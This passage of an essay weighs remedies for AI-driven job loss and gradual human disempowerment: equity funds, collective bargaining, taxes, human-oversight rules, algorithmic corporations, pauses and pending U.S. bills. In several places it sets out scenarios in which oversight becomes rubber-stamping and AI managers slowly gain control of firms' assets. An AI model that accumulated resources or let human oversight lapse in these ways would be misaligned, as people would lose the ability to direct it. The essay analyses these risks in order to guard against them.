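In the port example, shares in the port would keep paying the dockers after the last of them had left, which a wage agreement can't do. But the dockers would need to demand the shares before the cranes arrive. A 20-day strike could cost the owner $200 million before automation but only $40 million once machines can do 80 percent of the work. Suppose a tenth of the port's shares are worth $150 million. The owner would lose less by handing them over than by enduring a strike before automation, but would prefer the strike afterward.

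Dockers on the West Coast made a somewhat similar bargain in 1960. Their union let employers bring in machinery and drop old work rules. In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockers and to pay about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The deal protected the men who already had jobs, but it gave them no shares in the ports and did little for anyone who might have become a docker later.

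Many of the people losing work to AI have no employer to strike against. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a finding that ChatGPT's arrival reduced online job posts for writing and coding by 21 percent, and image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17 percent. Freelancers do much of this work, and American antitrust law can treat independent contractors who agree on a price as an illegal cartel. Collective licensing, one of the remedies the paper recommends, would suit them better than a strike. Under this arrangement, one organization licenses many people's work to AI companies and passes on the royalties.

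### Bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) applies the same idea to almost every kind of information, from scientific data to records of people's conversations with chatbots. It starts from the fact that information may be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero.

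Suppose a hundred news sites each send a reporter to cover the same flood. An AI company that wants to answer questions about the flood needs only one or two of their reports, so the sites will undercut one another until the price no longer covers the reporters' wages. If all hundred sell through one organization, the company has to make a deal with it or go without the reports.

Producers used to get some protection from copyright and from the difficulty of extracting insights from a mass of documents. Vincent and colleagues think AI weakens both. Once everyone can find the same facts, people with enough money to act on them gain the most. At the extreme, investors might pool more and more capital under a few human or AI decision makers, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity".

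To prevent this, Vincent and colleagues want trusted organizations to negotiate for large groups of people over how AI companies may use their information. The organizations could demand payment, reports from the company, or limits on what it does with the finished system. Few other remedies offer people both money and some control. Producers would have to block the ways companies take their work without asking, and regulators would have to confirm that bargaining together doesn't break antitrust law. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation or public ownership could replace such bargaining, because AI companies have a lot of political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders.

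A group that withholds information is using a new form of labor leverage, which weakens if companies can replace what the group provides. AI companies have already copied much of what people have published online, and nobody can withdraw it. If AI systems could learn enough from their own experiments, the news sites would have no more leverage than dockers at a fully automated port. Vincent and colleagues warn that without fresh information from people, AI could improve more slowly or even get worse in some respects. That seems right for information about floods and elections, but less so for mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer by itself.

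### Taxes and public funds

Governments could tax AI and use the money to replace lost wages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that a large and permanent fall in demand for labor would probably require long-term income support for much of the workforce. He suggested paying for it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. OpenAI's proposals, as The Decoder summarizes them, include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes them as a starting point for discussion.

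But a tax on profits raises nothing from a company with no profits. Sanders would instead tax the company's stock, which he called "far more valuable" in a speech quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*.

Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund would require any company with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI or advanced robotics to make a one-time transfer of half its stock to a public fund. A company with other businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business. The fund could not sell the stock and would pay out 5 percent of its own value each year. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that payments could start at more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America.

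Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. The payments would therefore leave almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support. He told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

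The bill addresses Millidge's warning that new companies would steadily dilute the holdings of today's owners. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would also apply to each new AI company when its sales reached the threshold. This would maintain the public's share of the American industry as new companies grew, but it would not help if those companies were in another country.

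### Income without control

A right to income entitles people to some of what AI produces, while a right to decide gives them a say in what AI companies build and whom they replace. Norway's government fund, one of the largest investors in the world, shows that an investor can profit from a company without having much say in its decisions. In 2025 the fund owned about 1 percent of Tesla and voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but about three quarters of the votes were in favor.

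OpenAI's offer would put the American public in a similar position. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the company might give the government a 5 percent stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same. A stake that size could bring in a lot of money but would rarely decide a vote. OpenAI also argues that access to AI should count as fundamental, like access to electricity, but having electricity doesn't let customers decide where the company builds its power stations.

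Sanders says he wants to go further and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". Half the votes would be enough to block a shareholder resolution, but not quite enough to pass one alone. Seven commissioners would cast these votes. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to a labor representative and another to an AI safety expert. Sanders expects the commission to resist decisions that could cause widespread job losses. Since shareholders usually elect directors and leave layoffs to managers, the commission would have to work mostly through company boards.

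Half the shares might not carry half the votes, either. The special share that Anthropic's founders control has 50.1 percent of the vote, so half of the company's ordinary shares would carry just under 25 percent. Perhaps to prevent this, the bill's summary says a company must hand over stock in exact proportion to its outstanding stock, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could hand over half of the special share. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a hostile analysis, notes that the bill would override company bylaws on issuing new shares.

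Owning AI companies could also make a government less willing to restrain them. Axios points out that even a 5 percent stake would give Washington a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of an OpenAI model. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) makes a similar objection from the right, that the government would have reasons never to let the companies fail. The bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could pay for them another way.

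If a new safety rule cut the value of the fund's stock by 10 percent, the annual payment would fall by about $100 per person, which most people could accept. If the payments grew until people lived on them, the same rule would cut everyone's income by a tenth, and voters might turn against it. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker 2026) defends public stakes by arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. A public that could vote on how companies used AI might well become more active, but it would also have a financial interest in the outcome.

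Worker ownership would give control to people who know the work. But if the employees of an AI company owned it, a few thousand engineers would become richer and the dockers would gain nothing. The dockers would do better to own the port. They could then automate it and share both the profits and the remaining work. Their children might be left out, because members of a cooperative that no longer needed labor would have little reason to admit new members and split the profits among more people.

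### Whether socialists could use the same machines

All these remedies leave the technology more or less as it is and change who benefits from it or who controls it. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks this is a mistake socialists often make. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he accuses them of treating technology as a neutral tool that better institutions could put to better use.

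Morozov draws on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American factories. Noble argued that when companies could automate in several ways, they systematically chose those that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when this was less efficient. A socialist government that took over such a factory would inherit machines designed on the assumption that workers should not make decisions. Morozov thinks chatbots are similarly shaped by the companies that built them, which trained them on cheaply collected text, sell access by usage, and chose a conversational style that encourages attachment.

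His main target is Aaron Benanav, who has designed an unusually detailed socialist economy. People would receive non-tradable credits for personal consumption, and firms would use separate points for production and investment. Firms would still compete but could not keep their earnings. Democratically governed Investment Boards would decide which projects to fund, weighing goals such as free time, care, the environment and the quality of work without reducing them to a single number.

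Funding firms for keeping people in good jobs would address the impersonal market pressure that makes firms automate. A coffee roaster who keeps people in good jobs might go bankrupt today, but could win funding for doing so under this remedy.

Morozov replies that boards like these would have to judge AI by values that AI was already changing. People are working out what authorship, teaching and intimacy mean while they use chatbots, and no assembly voted to make chatbots part of everyday life. A board could require AI to meet agreed measures of fairness and privacy and still produce something that seemed to users "designed over our heads". He prefers many experiments with real resources. A city might run open models in its schools and clinics under rules that residents set, and artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages.

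In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav presents the disagreement as a choice between letting projects multiply and asking what a technology is for before investing in it. He also complains that Morozov portrayed his system as one in which society fixes its values in advance and then applies them administratively. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replies by quoting his own earlier essay, which said that Benanav "insists that values are not fixed".

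Morozov is right on that narrow point. His deeper objection is that in Benanav's system democratic bodies still mainly set the values and the people who build things follow them. Benanav could probably answer this by letting engineers and users revise a project's goals during the work. Morozov faces a harder problem over money. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and if a hundred cities and cooperatives want them, somebody has to decide how many each gets, which is much the same job an Investment Board would do.

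Morozov's criticism also brings the left closer to what Kulveit and colleagues say about culture. If AI shapes what people want, it could still do so when they own it together. But Morozov's hopeful examples all assume that people will keep doing the teaching and archiving, which gradual-disempowerment accounts give reason to doubt.

### Depending on the state

An income funded by taxes on AI would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would rely more on the state just as it was losing its reasons to serve them.

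A government could respond to large protests in a city by delaying its residents' payments for a month. If the payment were $1,000 a year on top of wages, they would hardly notice, but if it were all they had, many would go home without the government having to arrest anyone.

One reply is to write the payment into the constitution. In Alaska, which Sanders offers as a model, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to protect the principal of a fund built from oil revenue, but the amendment didn't protect the dividend paid from it. The fund now has more than $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. In 2016, though, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that Alaskans had no right to a dividend that the legislature had not appropriated.

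Constitutional wording can matter a great deal, even in Alaska, which is funded largely by oil and investments and has no personal income tax. But Alaska's officials also obey their courts, and the federal government would respond if they stopped. A national government that no longer needed its citizens would have no higher authority over it.

Giving people their own shares would at least mean they didn't have to rely on a monthly government check. The shares would have to be impossible to sell, because Russians who received privatization vouchers in the 1990s often sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. The shares should also be the same kind that rich people own. A government can cut a benefit without alarming investors, but canceling ordinary shares would give every other shareholder reason to fear being next.

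This is probably the best protection available, and it improves on a basic income. It is still not a guarantee, because governments have often confiscated the property of one group while respecting everyone else's. It would work best if people also kept some other leverage over the government, such as an army that depended on their sons and daughters as soldiers.

### Competition between countries

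A socialist country would still compete with other states, and *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and colleagues, argues that such competition strongly influences how well states treat people. States organized in ways that make them stronger tend to survive, and others copy them out of fear or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Technology affects which forms of organization are strongest, so an apparently beneficial invention can leave people worse off if it favors unequal states.

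The Soviet Union is a grim precedent because abolishing private ownership of the factories didn't remove the pressure to compete, and the government used that pressure to justify terrible things. In 1931 Stalin told factory managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up before its enemies crushed it. The state was already taking grain from peasants to help pay for industry, and millions of people starved over the next two years.

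More systematic evidence also suggests that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states. Leaders fear that falling behind will leave their countries vulnerable to attack or coercion, so they choose policies that speed adoption.

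Suppose two countries each produce 100. One spends 70 on its people and invests 30, which makes its economy grow 6 percent a year. The other spends 20 on its people, invests 80 and grows 16 percent a year. After ten years, the second economy is about two and a half times as large as the first. In an industrial economy, the second country would probably have ruined itself, because hungry and uneducated workers produce little. If AI did the work, neglecting people would no longer reduce output in this way.

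American critics quoted in The Center Square make a more immediate version of this objection, saying the Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters overseas if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. But it could not stop investors from backing a foreign company instead.

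A socialist can reply with Scott Alexander's argument about growth. If supporting people takes a shrinking share of a growing economy, a rival that spends nothing on its people will eventually gain very little by it. Small countries that are generous to their people also survive next to powerful ones today, partly because they have allies. Since only a few countries lead in AI, they could conceivably agree to limit the race between them.

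The reply about growth is much more convincing about income than about control. Feeding people might take a tiny fraction of a rich country's output, but letting them overrule AI could slow every decision, including military ones. A country under threat might therefore keep paying its citizens long after they had lost the power to overrule AI. Public ownership would not prevent this relative disempowerment without an agreement between rival countries or limits on what AI may decide.

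### Winning in time

Socialists have usually expected workers to win changes like these, but AI may weaken workers before that happens. Sanders sees a related problem in Congress, because AI companies can spend heavily against politicians who oppose them.

Sweden's unions tried to gain ownership of companies gradually when they were about as strong as any in the world. In 1976 their main federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner, under which large companies would each year issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to funds that workers controlled. If a company's annual profit was 10 percent of its value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Employers organized mass protests, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds less than a decade later.

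The Sanders bill would take half the stock within about 90 days, so workers wouldn't have to stay strong for decades. But they, or some other majority, would have to be very strong once to pass it, and American unions are much weaker than Sweden's were.

The best reason for hope is that workers' leverage might increase before it disappears. In a simple model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. While wages are rising, the people who do the remaining tasks would be scarce and hard to do without. The forty technicians who keep the port's cranes running, for example, could use that position to demand shares for everyone the cranes had replaced.

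The technicians might not want to strike for former dockers. People whose pay is rising seldom feel that they are about to become unnecessary, and the technicians could easily ask for more money for themselves instead. A union would have to persuade them to strike when they had least to complain about. Unions have sometimes achieved this kind of solidarity, but usually among people who expected to need it in return.

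People other than workers could also win a public stake. Those who had already lost their jobs could still vote, and owners might offer something to avoid unrest. Some owners have already made offers, mostly of income. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains OpenAI's reasoning that if wealth goes mainly to those who "own the robots", more people should own them. OpenAI has not proposed giving these new owners the power to shut AI systems down.

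If income is easier to get than control, unions and voters should probably use their leverage to gain control first. People can make a government raise a dividend later if they still have power over it. If they lost a vote on company boards or a legal right to refuse automation, they would find it much harder to recover from owners who no longer needed them and might, as in Frase's exterminism, regard them as a danger.

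## Remedies if the problem is human loss of control to machines

A seat on a company board gives workers little power if the board approves whatever an AI system recommends. On the displacement reading, people lose influence because machines take over decisions, so the remedy is to keep people making them, whoever owns the machines. Most of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose aim to do this. They admit that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

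### Measures, limits, delegates and research

Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and studying how to keep whole societies serving human interests.

Besides the economic and legal measures already described, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, how many people form close relationships with chatbots, and how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies. It also proposes looking for early signs that a loss of human influence in one system is causing losses in another, for instance by following AI's part in lobbying.

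These measures would show machines displacing people, but they could easily miss rich people displacing everyone else. A television network owned by one billionaire would count as entirely human if its presenters were human. One economic measure concerns wealth, but it compares industries that rely on AI with industries that rely on people, so a family that owned firms in both could take more from its workers in each without changing the comparison.

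To limit AI, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's autonomy in some fields, stop it from owning assets or trading in certain markets, and tax AI revenue. Social norms against unaccountable AI could also limit it.

To strengthen people's influence, Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, AI systems whose work people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and for bargaining together. They also suggest AI delegates that would faithfully represent individual people while keeping up with other AI systems. Suppose a city publishes 4,000 pages of plans for a new port. Few residents would read them, but each resident's delegate could, and it could object if the port would flood that resident's street.

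AI delegates could make people more equal, since only companies and rich residents can now pay someone to read the plans. But if a resident's free delegate gets a minute of computing time and the port owner's delegate gets a year, the owner will still win most of the arguments. The proposal therefore needs a rule for distributing computing power.

The research would be on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human values. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has yet offered a compelling picture of such a society. Socialists have at least proposed some, such as Benanav's Investment Boards, which are meant to direct an entire economy toward aims other than profit. But a board can fund good jobs only if the economy still needs human workers.

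### A human signature on every decision

A rule requiring human oversight shows why Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Suppose a bank's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a day, and the law requires a person to approve each decision. The bank needs about 208 reviewers working eight hours a day if they spend ten minutes on each decision, but only seven if they glance at the screen for 20 seconds and click. A bank with seven reviewers technically complies with the law and can offer cheaper loans than a bank with 208.

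Diesel locomotives had no boiler fire for a fireman to tend, but union contracts and some state laws kept firemen in the cab on American railroads. The railroads campaigned against this for years, and in 1963 an arbitration board that Congress had set up let them eliminate most of the firemen's jobs on freight trains. The rules benefited many workers for decades, but they did not save most of the jobs from the railroads' sustained opposition.

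Legal requirements for human oversight also give some workers leverage. If no loan is valid without a human signature, the reviewers can stop the bank by refusing to sign. The requirement would restore some of the structural power that workers had lost to the technology, and a reviewers' union would probably defend it harder than the general public would. Both readings therefore give a reason to support it.

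Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic about ordinary safeguards. Sahoo argues that institutions focus on visible crises, neglect slow ones, and come to treat human deliberation as a delay to avoid, and that people lose the ability to object as institutions bypass them. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with them. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, because a loan reviewer who has clicked "approve" for ten years may no longer know how to judge an application.

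Sahoo therefore recommends deliberate inefficiency. People would have to make certain important decisions themselves, however slowly, and constitutions would protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems. Sahoo would also restrict corporate political speech, so that companies could not turn economic power into political power. Many on the left have long wanted such restrictions for reasons unrelated to machines.

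### Firms that people own and AI runs

A ban on AI owning assets would rule out the outcome in the earlier table of lost wages in which AI systems hold wealth themselves, but it would not affect AI-run firms with passive shareholders. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form for such firms called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Delaware currently requires a corporation's directors to be human.

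Every action by an A-corp would need a digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Arbel and colleagues want this because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so after an accident nobody may know which system caused it or who owned that system. Investigators would use the certificate to trace the action to a human owner.

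An A-corp would also give the courts something to take away from an AI system. A system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it should avoid crimes that would make its A-corp lose either one. A-corps that trusted the wrong systems would lose their assets and go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues would keep property away from AI to limit its power, while Arbel and colleagues would let AI manage property so that the law could punish it.

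Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because an AI manager may have no leisure to choose over work. They rely on voters to address the loss of political power. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it earned trust.

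They are right that keeping AI from holding property would not by itself spread wealth more evenly. But their reliance on voters assumes that votes would still influence a state that no longer needed its citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

A-corps would also not in themselves make ownership more equal. Each would have an identifiable human owner, but one person could own ten thousand. That person would have real power at first, since Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner could take all of a firm's assets as dividends and close it. They add that an owner might prefer to pay successful AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the firm's assets on their own goals. If that made the managers perform better, rival owners would have to do the same, and competition could slowly raise the machines' share of the assets.

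### Technology that keeps people useful

Drago and Laine are wary of relying on governments and companies to coordinate, because those that hold back lose out to competitors. They would rather build technology that changes what powerful organizations need. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they call the three parts of this program avert, diffuse and democratize.

To avert disasters, Drago and Laine recommend specific defenses, such as testing sewage for new diseases, killing airborne germs with ultraviolet light, and using AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Governments would support this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Drago and Laine think such defenses are good in themselves, and they also fear that a disaster would give governments a reason to take control of AI.

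To diffuse AI, developers would build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them, and small businesses would adapt models to their local knowledge. A chief executive can be important to a company even if somebody else is better at every task, and people might likewise stay important by directing teams of more capable AI systems. Diffusing AI in this way would prolong the period in which employers and governments need people. New laws and technology would democratize institutions by tying them more closely to the people they serve.

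The program comes close to the left's argument because it tries to preserve the need for human work, which strikes depend on. But customers may not want what it offers. If a company can buy either a tool that makes its bookkeeper twice as productive or an agent that does all the bookkeeping for less, it will probably buy the agent. In April 2025 Drago and Laine answered that AI was still bad at long, vague tasks, which gave people at least a few years. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

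Useful tools also have owners. Drago and Laine's example of a product that kept people firmly in charge was Cursor, a coding tool from what was then the fastest-growing AI startup. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in December 2026. Their precedent for a technology that spreads power was the personal computer, which reached almost every desk but also made Microsoft one of the world's most valuable companies.

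Drago and Laine accept that the tools only delay the problem. They expect that eventually few people will be able to compete with AI, and most will have to delegate work to it and own part of it. They hope ownership will have spread widely by then, so their remedy also depends on who owns the machines. But they want people to become small owners largely by competing, which is closer to the old ideal of a nation of independent farmers and shopkeepers than to socialism. Marx expected large firms to keep absorbing small ones, and a socialist would ask what would prevent that this time.

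### Halting or slowing development

Others want to stop the technology or at least slow it down. Drago and Laine describe a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for an international body that would decide when anyone could release a general-purpose model or train a model with more than 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The parameter limit would cover some models smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

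A pause in AI development would help the dockers by giving them more years without automated cranes in which to strike for shares in the port. But the pause itself would leave ownership unchanged, and a limit on how fast models improved might keep today's leading companies in the lead.

Drago and Laine oppose a pause because somebody would have to enforce it. They group it with plans to put advanced AI under a single national project and with Nick Bostrom's imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras around the neck. Each would give a few people enormous power on the promise that they would use it well. They recall that Marxists expected the dictatorship of the proletariat to wither away, and that Stalin used it to rule. PauseAI concedes that centralization could create a single point of failure.

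Comparing an agency that only enforces a ban to a national project goes too far, because the project would have AI that could replace workers, soldiers and officials, and the agency would not. While the ban lasted, the government would still need its citizens. The greater danger would come when the agency lifted the ban and decided who could build first. The surveillance needed for enforcement also depends on how large a model must be before the ban applies. Finding everyone who could train a small model might require something like Bostrom's cameras, but only a few companies can train the largest models, though that number would grow as computing got cheaper.

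### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed much milder controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on the most advanced AI models. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, developers would publish reports on their models' capabilities and risks, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

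Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grew and require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. AI researchers, who are among the best-paid workers in the world, would be the first workers to benefit from that ban. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

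Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues or the sponsors describe concerns who owns AI companies or receives their profits. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would transfer some money, but only to people whom AI had harmed by accident, so a docker who lost a job to an automated crane that worked as intended could claim nothing.

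The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft that, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, included workforce development and the tracking of AI's effects on labor. The July bill took only the part on frontier oversight, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Congress thus had several bills to control AI and a separate one, from Sanders, to share its profits.

### Unions and conservatives

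The humans-versus-machines framing has a political advantage because people who disagree about property can agree on it. In March 2026 unions, faith groups, conservatives and progressives issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin announced it in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The supporters include Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reports that they want to prohibit developing superintelligence.

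Similar alliances have formed in Congress. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, wants AI companies to "show they've done their homework" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), but she seems very unlikely to vote to take half their stock.

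A socialist could object that these alliances hold together only because they avoid asking who should own AI. A union that wants public ownership and a conservative who considers it theft can both sign a statement that people must stay in charge, and so can the AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in December for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Such standards could still leave Altman with far more control than a docker.

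The objection is partly unfair to the declaration. One of the declaration's five themes is avoiding concentration of power, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also signed a letter, organized by unions and their allies, that asked Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation, as the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records.

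The two framings can appear in the same speech. At a union event in April, Sanders accused Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Ellison of wanting to replace workers, then added, "Some of us are old-fashioned, and we believe in human beings" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026).

Workers have gained from alliances like this before. In 1847 Tory landowners who disliked the manufacturers helped pass the Ten Hours Act, which shortened the working day for women and young people in British textile mills. The Act took no property from the mill owners, and the landowners would hardly have voted for it if it had, but Marx still called it the victory of a principle.

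A union can sign a declaration about human control without giving anything up. But if it drops its demand for shares to keep conservative allies, its members may no longer have the bargaining power to renew that demand a few years later.

### A citizens' fund and ten families

Suppose a citizens' fund owns 51 percent of every AI firm in a country of 100 million people, but AI systems make nearly all the firms' decisions. The firms earn $2 trillion a year, so the fund's share comes to $10,200 per citizen. The systems recommend paying out a quarter of the profits and spending the rest on computing power, which would leave each citizen with $2,550.

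Someone who accepted the extension reading would approve of much of this. No small class receives most of the gains, and the citizens have a majority at every shareholders' meeting, so they could vote for the full $10,200. A socialist who cared mainly about exploitation might be satisfied except for the 49 percent that still goes to private investors. One who cared about impersonal compulsion would be less satisfied, because the firms still compete, and the managers may be right that a higher dividend would ruin the firms.

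On the displacement reading, the income is welcome, and the 51 percent gives people a legal right to take back control. But the main problem remains, because the fund's trustees learn what the firms are doing from AI systems that the firms run, and they can only replace one AI manager with another. If they approve every recommendation for 20 years, there may be nobody left who could run a power station without help, and the citizens will own most of an economy they can't direct. As a precaution, the trustees could overrule the managers now and then, while people can still check whether the firms obey.

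Now suppose that ten families own all the firms and people make every decision, while AI does the rest of the work. On the displacement reading, this human control is good, and a survey of corporate decisions would find none made by AI. But the same reading gives reason to fear that the control won't last. Each family could get ahead of the other nine by letting AI make its decisions faster than people can, so all ten would need a law or a pact to stop them. The government would also depend on the ten families for most of its revenue and have little need of anyone else.

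On the extension reading, this is close to the permanent aristocracy that Drago and Laine describe. Most people would have neither work nor property, and would live on whatever the families or their government chose to give them. A socialist could approve of little except that people still made the decisions. Ten families can't make every decision in an economy themselves, so they would have to employ many managers, engineers and auditors, who could stop the firms by refusing to work. These employees would probably be well paid and slow to strike for anyone else, but the unemployed could at least try to persuade them. The firms in which the citizens' fund owns 51 percent would have hardly any employees to persuade.
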